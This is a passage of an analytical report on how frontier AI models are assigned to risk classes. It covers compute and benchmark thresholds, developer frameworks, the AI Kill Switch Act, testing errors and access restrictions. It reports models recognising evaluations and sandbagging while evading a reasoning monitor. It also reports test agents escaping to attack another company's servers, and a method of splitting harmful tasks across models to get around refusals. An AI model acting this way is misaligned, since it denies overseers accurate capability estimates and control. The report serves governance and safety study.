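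Designation has modest formal consequences. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

A benchmark can detect gains from better training methods that a compute count would miss. But a total score can hide the abilities that matter most. Suppose a benchmark has 90 routine tasks and 10 hard ones, and the threshold for restriction is 80%. A model that completes 85 routine tasks and no hard ones is restricted. A specialised model that completes 65 routine tasks and all the hard ones scores 75% and is not restricted, even though it may be more useful to a skilled attacker. Separate thresholds for routine and hard tasks would correct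 this particular error.

What the benchmark measures also limits the class. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the class if it was poor at hacking.

### Threat scenarios

Developers' policies mostly use threat scenarios that describe who might cause harm, how much a model would help them, and what the result would be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main classes, High and Critical, in each of three areas. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. Critical covers abilities that open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

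Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind calls its classes critical capability levels. The table paraphrases the main definitions, using the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Class | What a model in the class can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
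| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, complete the whole production cycle without people |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
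| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving each OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, by 2024 standards |
| OpenAI Critical, AI self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
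| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams to make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

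Unlike a compute figure, these definitions identify the harm that worries the developer. They also specify who receives the help. CB-1 and CB-2 need different tests because a model that gives an expert little help might still greatly increase what a novice can do.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" weaken a class boundary because two careful people could apply them to the same model and reach different results. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, partly because the thresholds often relied on subjective terms without measurable conditions.

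The wording of a class can also exclude something dangerous by accident. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High cybersecurity class is vague and depends on "automating" attacks, although a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could automate their work. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk more broadly and includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. A model that makes a hundred criminals ten times as productive, but still needs them to carry out the attacks, fits this broader description more easily than the High threshold.

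Even a detailed definition leaves room for interpretation. When OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical class in September 2026, it explained that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The formal definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and to "critical" real-world systems. OpenAI may have shortened the definition for ordinary readers, but an outsider with only the explanation would draw the line lower. The definition may also change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

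Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" creates a different difficulty, because expected harm depends on the world as well as the model. If hospitals and power companies fixed most of their software, the same model could do less damage and might drop out of the class. This may be the right result, but it means a tester cannot classify the model without also estimating the strength of everyone's defences.

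The consequences of crossing a boundary can also change. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause and separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Crossing a boundary now commits Anthropic to less than it did in 2023.

### Distance from the best model

The EU's compute threshold is a proxy for a class defined by distance from the frontier. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise definition for deciding which developers need outside auditors. It counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

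A class defined by closeness to the frontier keeps up with progress without anyone having to revise a number, and it directs scarce auditors to the systems people understand least. But it measures danger poorly, because a model can leave the class without becoming safer. Suppose the best model of January 2026 can help a novice make a pathogen, and a small company releases a model with the same ability in June 2027. If the frontier has moved on, the second model is about seventeen months behind and outside the class, although the pathogen is just as deadly. The second model may also be cheaper, or available for anyone to download.

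The boundary also depends on which model counts as the best. Developers now withhold some of their strongest models, so an outsider who measures from the best public model would set the boundary lower than someone who knows about the unreleased ones.

A similar problem arises when a developer judges a model by how much it adds to what is already available. OpenAI partly avoids this in its High class for biology by comparing models with the tools of 2021. Suppose help becomes dangerous when it raises a novice's chance of success by 30 percentage points, and each of five successive models adds 8. The fourth model crosses the line if it is compared with the tools of 2021, because the total increase is then 32 points, but no model crosses it if each is compared only with its predecessor. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned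 that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

### What a secret boundary does

The agencies finished the framework for the June order by early August, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra.

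Because the framework is voluntary, a developer cannot violate it, but one that wants to follow it has trouble planning. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves, allow time for a possible 30-day review, and consider whether their staff have the necessary security clearances. A developer that follows this advice can learn how capable its model is, but not whether it is capable enough to be covered. Depending on how cautious it is, a company might then prepare every advanced model for review or none.

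Secrecy also affects some developers more than others. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can schedule a release around them, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

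There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Semafor's columnist thought the reviews were mainly meant to give the government a head start on what was coming. That could be useful for cyber offence and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway. Secrecy also makes cheating harder. If the test tasks were public, a developer could train a model on them to raise its score for a customer, or train it to fail them and stay out of the class.

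This is a good argument for hiding the tasks, but a weaker one for hiding the threshold. Under the order, developers can ask the government whether models still under development are covered. Suppose a developer has many versions of a model, spread evenly over a 100-point scale, and gets a yes or no for each one it submits. If it always submits a version from the middle of the remaining range, it could locate the threshold to within one point after seven answers, because each answer halves the range and 2^7 is 128. In practice, the government might notice, and the developer could not measure its versions exactly on a scale it had never seen. Still, large developers that take part repeatedly can learn something about where the line is that outsiders can't.

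De Mooy recommends publishing the criteria for designation while keeping the methods of assessment classified, as export controls have done for decades. Under those controls, the government published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations. For AI, she would publish the kinds of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the process for reaching a decision. Some developers would be tempted to stop just below a public threshold, but the government could respond by testing models that come close.

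The harder problem is that outsiders cannot correct errors in a classified threshold. The NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, whose staff could check the threshold without publishing it. This seems a better remedy for technical errors than for unequal access, which only some form of public criteria would fix.

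### Capability from outside the training run

A boundary that suits a model when training ends can be wrong for it a month later, because models can be improved after training. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of doing this, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and giving the model access to tools. They estimated that most of these methods improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

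A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is well below the EU's line. Fine-tuning might add only 1% to that compute, for a total of 4.04 × 10^24, yet make the model perform on the relevant tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above the line. If another company does the fine-tuning, the Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original compute.

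OpenAI deals with part of this problem by defining its Critical class for cybersecurity in terms of a "tool-augmented" model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. These reviews give OpenAI repeated chances to notice that a model now belongs in a higher class. With open-weight models, other people can still add tools and further training after the last review.

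Users can also get more from a model by using more computation on each task, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the attempt that works. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this kind of computation could undermine governance based on training compute. The effect depends on when the extra computation is used. The EU's count includes computation that developers use to generate training data before release, but not computation that customers use afterwards to get more capability from the system.

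Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance over 100 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure may be lower. The attacker also needs a way to recognise success, which is easier for a break-in than for a new pathogen. Even so, a benchmark threshold that specifies one attempt would class this model very differently from one that specifies a hundred, so the definition should state the number of attempts as well as the score.

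A combination of models can have dangerous abilities that no single model in it has. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can divide a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The capable model handles difficult parts that look innocent, and the weaker one does the rest. In the paper's experiments, combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

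A similar failure can occur when neither model is very capable. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model enters the higher class if it can do eight. One model can do steps one to six and another can do steps five to ten. Each can do six, so both stay in the lower class, but a person with access to both can complete the task. Lowering the threshold to six would move both into the higher class, along with many models whose missing steps no other model can do. Testing every combination is impractical, since 50 models already make 1,225 pairs. Developers could at least test a new model together with the strongest open-weight models, which an attacker can most easily get.

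### One model sold as two products

Boundaries also fail when a rule does not specify whether it classifies models or products. Anthropic reportedly sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A rule that classifies models would put both products in the same class, but a rule that classifies products might put the more heavily safeguarded one in a lower class, because its safeguards block the requests that would show what it can do.

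The June order refers to "AI models", so Fable and Mythos would presumably share a designation. This fits the purpose of a capability class, because safeguards may fail, the developer can change them overnight, and a thief who steals the weights gets the model without them. But restricting both products identically would ignore safeguards that do reduce harm. A rule can avoid this problem by classifying the model and then setting separate terms for each product.

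### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

A bill in Congress shows how several boundaries can together exclude a case its supporters probably care about. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act after a serious incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, and its definitions fit the attack poorly.

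A system is covered only if it used computing worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A leading developer's most advanced model would probably meet this threshold, but the threshold moves with the price of computing. If a dollar buys 5 × 10^17 operations, $100 million buys 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's figure. If the price halves, the threshold rises to 10^26. The bill leaves the calculation to the department without specifying whether to use prices from the time of training or current ones. If the department uses current prices, a model could drop out of the class just because computing had become cheaper.

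The company must also offer the technology to third parties and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. If that interpretation is right, the bill does not cover the model.

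OpenAI's released products might bring the company under the law, depending on what "such technology" means in the revenue test. If the phrase refers to all of a company's covered systems together, OpenAI would easily qualify, and its duties could extend to unreleased models, since the definition of "covered technology" does not mention release. If the phrase refers to one system at a time, every new model starts with no revenue. A model that went on sale in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not count towards coverage until 2028. A company that sold one model as two products, each earning $300 million, might also avoid coverage if the department treated them as separate systems.

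Even if the model qualifies, the attack must also be a "covered incident", which has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation. This looks like structured testing, so the exclusion would seem to apply.

The opposing argument is that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents were attacking another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment and simulates real-world conditions, and by then the environment was no longer controlled and the conditions were no longer simulated. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that an escaped test still falls under that phrase, even if it no longer counts as red-teaming. A court might reply that "other"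 tests must also be controlled, since otherwise the definition of red-teaming would achieve very little.

If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would still have to match one of the listed types of incident. One type requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others cover resisting a shutdown order and hiding from a monitoring system. The best candidate is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI intended its agents to practise exploitation, but presumably not against Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the attack qualifies.

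The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, so its sponsors have time to revise it. As drafted, it would let the department update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year, which might be enough to cover unreleased models. It would not let the department update the definition of "covered incident". Congress would have to change the exclusion itself to make sure the bill covers a test that affects the real world, for example by limiting the exclusion to incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

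## Assigning a system to a class, and the errors in doing so

Once a rule-maker has set the boundaries between classes, someone has to assign each system to a class. Testers cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer what a system could do elsewhere from its scores on particular tests. They may place it too low (under-classification) or too high (over-classification).

A developer usually chooses the tests, tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs the tests, interprets the scores and assigns the model to a class, often with some doubt remaining. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers all these steps.

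### Choosing the tests

A company can't ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen to find out how much a model would help them, so it has to choose a safer test for whether the model has reached the threshold. For its High class in biology, OpenAI hypothesized that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions on these subjects. On three of them, the threshold is roughly the score that would put a human expert in the top fifth. On the fourth, it is 80%, which is what experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer.

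OpenAI has less evidence to draw on for the Critical class, which concerns new threats. It based the thresholds for its four current tests largely on expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests, and calls the thresholds preliminary. Astra scored below all four thresholds. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the experts had suggested 0.5, Astra would have exceeded the threshold with the same ability.

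### Bringing out the full ability

A model that refuses to answer a question gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. On OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, well below the threshold of 80%. Of its 22 failures, 16 were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers and 6 were mistakes. When OpenAI counted the 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%.

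Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra independently, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%. Astra passes the threshold by either method, but a tester who relied on the raw score would have concluded that it didn't. For the most sensitive abilities, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse.

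Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too early. In one assessment, OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and exploit them. The model had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents to which it could delegate work. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

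Computing budgets have the same effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On its larger simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve with more.

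A test result is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, as OpenAI describes its own evaluations. This matters most when the result is just under a threshold, because more time or better tools might take the model over it.

### What an outside evaluator can check

Developers do most of the classification themselves and set the thresholds in their own policies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised on whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the company's leadership then decided.

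Outside evaluators can run tests that the developer did not design and check whether a claimed attack works. They have a harder time checking whether the developer tried hard enough in its own tests or left out an inconvenient result. They also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

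Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They also warned that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Auditors should therefore report which version they tested and which changes would make the finding obsolete.

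### How too few attempts hide an ability

A model may succeed at a hard task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, testers who make ten attempts have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing only failures and missing the ability.

The 3/*n* bound for clean conduct runs also applies to failed attempts, but it is only approximate when *n* is as small as ten. Testers can find an exact one-sided 95% bound on the true success rate, *r*, by setting the probability of ten failures, (1 − *r*)^10, equal to 5%. This gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

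More attempts help, but the number needed grows quickly as the success rate falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, testers need 29 attempts if the true rate is 10% and 299 if it is 1%. This is expensive when each attempt can use 100 million tokens, which may be why testers often make only ten.

AISI's best-known cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) shows what such small samples can establish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the same model's development), which finished in 6 of 10.

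The samples are too small to establish by themselves that the later checkpoint is better, although its observed success rate is twice as high. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the later one. If both were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint never completed and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

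GPT-5.5's results on "The Last Ones" illustrate the same problem. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI reports 2 of 10, compared with 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally capable, a gap as large as 7 against 2 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A gap as large as 7 against 3 would arise about 18% of the time, so one extra success for GPT-5.5 makes the evidence that Sol is better much weaker.

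These uncertainties matter less if the threshold depends only on whether a model can complete an attack at all. Three successes prove that Mythos Preview could do so on this network, but even ten attempts without a success would not have ruled it out. Had AISI made only five attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would have failed all of them about 17% of the time, and a tester might have placed it in a lower class.

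Testers can get more information from each attempt by recording partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first comparison. But if a model gets stuck early, the later steps go untested. "Cooling Tower" tests attacks on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that it had to get through first. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Starting some attempts halfway through the range would test the later steps separately.

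The choice of version can also change how two developers' models compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On "The Last Ones", the earlier version of Mythos Preview scored the same as GPT-5.5, but the later version scored higher.

### Models that recognise a test

More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing.

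More recent models often mention in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, that they suspect they are being evaluated. In Apollo Research's tests, reported in the Astra system card, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

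OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. When a judging model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, while the reasoning in the original conversations did so in 0.76%. The original conversations came from several models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the replay.

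Most of this evidence concerns conduct. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's capability score, and might even make the model try harder. But on one set of very difficult hacking tasks, OpenAI found that much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that wrongly decides this may give up on a task it could have completed, and testers would then underestimate its capability even though it wasn't trying to deceive them.

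### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide an ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might have trained it to, or it might be trying to avoid a restriction. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people tell or train a model to underperform and then test whether anyone can detect it.

OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and collected three answers per question. When it told the models to underperform, both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the threshold had been 80%, the instruction would have moved them into a lower class.

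OpenAI then had a second AI system monitor the models' reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and it caught none of Astra's on a set of software tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not be able to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag but gives little indication of whether it would do so uninstructed.

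In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI and elsewhere looked for better ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably, and examining only what the models wrote was not enough.

Further training on the test task did restore the sandbagging models to their full performance, even when the training used only a single correct example. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back.

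This weakness matters less for classification than for detecting deception. A tester who wants to know what a model can do can use the score after training, whatever caused it to rise. But the method may not work on a model that learned to sandbag by itself, because the researchers created the sandbagging in these models, and it may have been easier to undo. Testers can also look for scores that fall when they expected a rise. Astra scored 0% on a protein-binding test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI has since retired that test because of flaws, and such a drop can have causes other than sandbagging, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts.

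### Placing a model too high as a precaution

Because tests can miss so much, developers sometimes place a model in a higher class before they have shown that it belongs there. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The precaution had therefore restricted the model 25 days earlier than waiting for that conclusion would have.

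Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *q* be the probability that a model belongs in the higher class, *U* the cost of wrongly placing it in the lower one, and *O* the cost of wrongly placing it in the higher one. Placing it in the higher class has the lower expected cost when *qU* > (1 − *q*)*O*, or equivalently when:

*q* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

If under-classification would be twenty times as bad as over-classification, the developer should choose the higher class whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

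Suppose that, before testing, there is a 30% chance that a model can complete a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and a 70% chance that it can't do it at all. After ten failures, there is still a 13% chance that the model has the ability, so the developer should treat it as belonging to the higher class. It would take 21 failures in a row to bring the probability below 4.8%. With these invented numbers, a developer with the resources to run 21 attempts might avoid restrictions that a developer who stopped at ten would have to apply.

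The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't indicate how likely the developer thinks it is that the system belongs to the higher class. It could describe a 5% chance or a 90% chance, and since testing can never bring the probability to zero, a cautious developer could use it about almost any advanced model. Publishing even a rough estimate of *q* would let outsiders tell a borderline case from a near-certainty, and check later how often the developer's precautions had been necessary.

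### When high scores exaggerate the danger

Over-classification can also result from tests that have become too easy. A test is saturated when new models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI placed Astra in the High class for biology as a precaution after the model passed three of the four tests, but it thinks two of those three may be saturated. It has already retired the tests it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity because they were saturated. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models also succeed so often at AISI's shorter cyber tasks that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

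A perfect score may also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that the model had encountered many of the flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are much stronger evidence of ability than the perfect score.

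The biology tests raise a deeper problem because they measure knowledge, while the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. Astra scored 55.78% on virology questions, even without adjustment for refusals, while human experts averaged 22.1%. A system that answers questions this well might be an excellent adviser, but the novice would still have to carry out the laboratory work.

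Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with help from AI models or with only the internet on a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of constructing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

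The trial is good evidence against assuming that a high score on a knowledge test means a large benefit to novices, but it does not show that the benefit was zero. So few people finished that a rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would nearly double the rate. The models also date from mid-2025, more than a year before Astra, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

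### How OpenAI's cybersecurity placements changed

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings went from a precautionary High to a confirmed Critical in about seven months. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning about models in development, and OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without having established that it met the threshold.

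| Model | Placement in cybersecurity | Evidence OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, as a precaution | Not enough to rule the High level out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Found flaws and parts of exploits, but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | A specialised model, better than Sol at narrow offensive tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Possibly Critical, as a precaution | Early tests and expert assessments |
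| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November 2026 | Critical | A version of Astra that did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks |

The step from High to Critical depends on whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Astra did so in the browser test and again against the core of an operating system, where it took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

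Outside testing has confirmed only part of this. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to results published by OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. These results are strong evidence of a large increase in ability. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems, so Irregular's results differ from OpenAI's on this point.

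The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time or better tools, and may have chosen easier targets. AISI's test on the Zero Energy network, where Astra took control in every run it completed, adds some independent support, though no human defenders were watching. But the evidence that Astra can defeat hardened real-world software comes mainly from OpenAI's staff. They published two examples, while the definition refers to "many" such systems, so the company must have judged that the ability would extend to others.

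There is even less independent evidence for the rating of GPT-6 Cyber. NDTV reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. International Business Times Australia cautioned that independent verification was limited so far. The best outside support concerns particular findings, such as Mozilla's severity ratings for the Firefox flaws. A senior Mozilla engineer also praised the model's work. Help Net Security quotes Dragos, an industrial security company, which found that a "frontier model" could discover two unknown flaws in software used to manage electrical equipment. Neither Mozilla nor Dragos assessed whether GPT-6 Cyber meets the Critical definition.

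An error in the Critical rating would probably be an over-classification, since OpenAI has no higher class in cybersecurity. It would mainly hurt defenders. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) describes a briefing in which OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate security work. The company withheld the names of the browser and operating system because many machines may still have the flaws. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws, OpenAI could let an outside evaluator repeat the tests that decided the classification, with the same software, tools and time.

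## Setting the restrictions and deciding who gets access

Even after a model is assigned to a capability class, someone has to decide how much of its ability to withhold, and from whom. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but not GPT-6 Cyber, although both are in its Critical class.

### From no deployment to public release

The table sets out the main options, from strictest to loosest.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs |
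|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Misuse by anyone with ordinary access, and harm from the model's own actions in use | All of the model's benefits |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Defenders and scientists outside the company go without |
| Named partners | Misuse by anyone the developer has not chosen | Everyone else waits, however trustworthy they are |
| Trusted access by tier | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Delay and paperwork, and the exclusion of honest people who lack the right evidence |
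| Public release with dangerous functions blocked | Misuse that the safeguards recognise | Interruptions to harmless work |

Neither of the first two options stops a thief from stealing the weights, and internal use still allows incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The looser options require many more judgements, each based on less information. A developer that works with named partners can examine a few dozen organisations closely, but after a public release it has to judge every request, usually without knowing who sent it.

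### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

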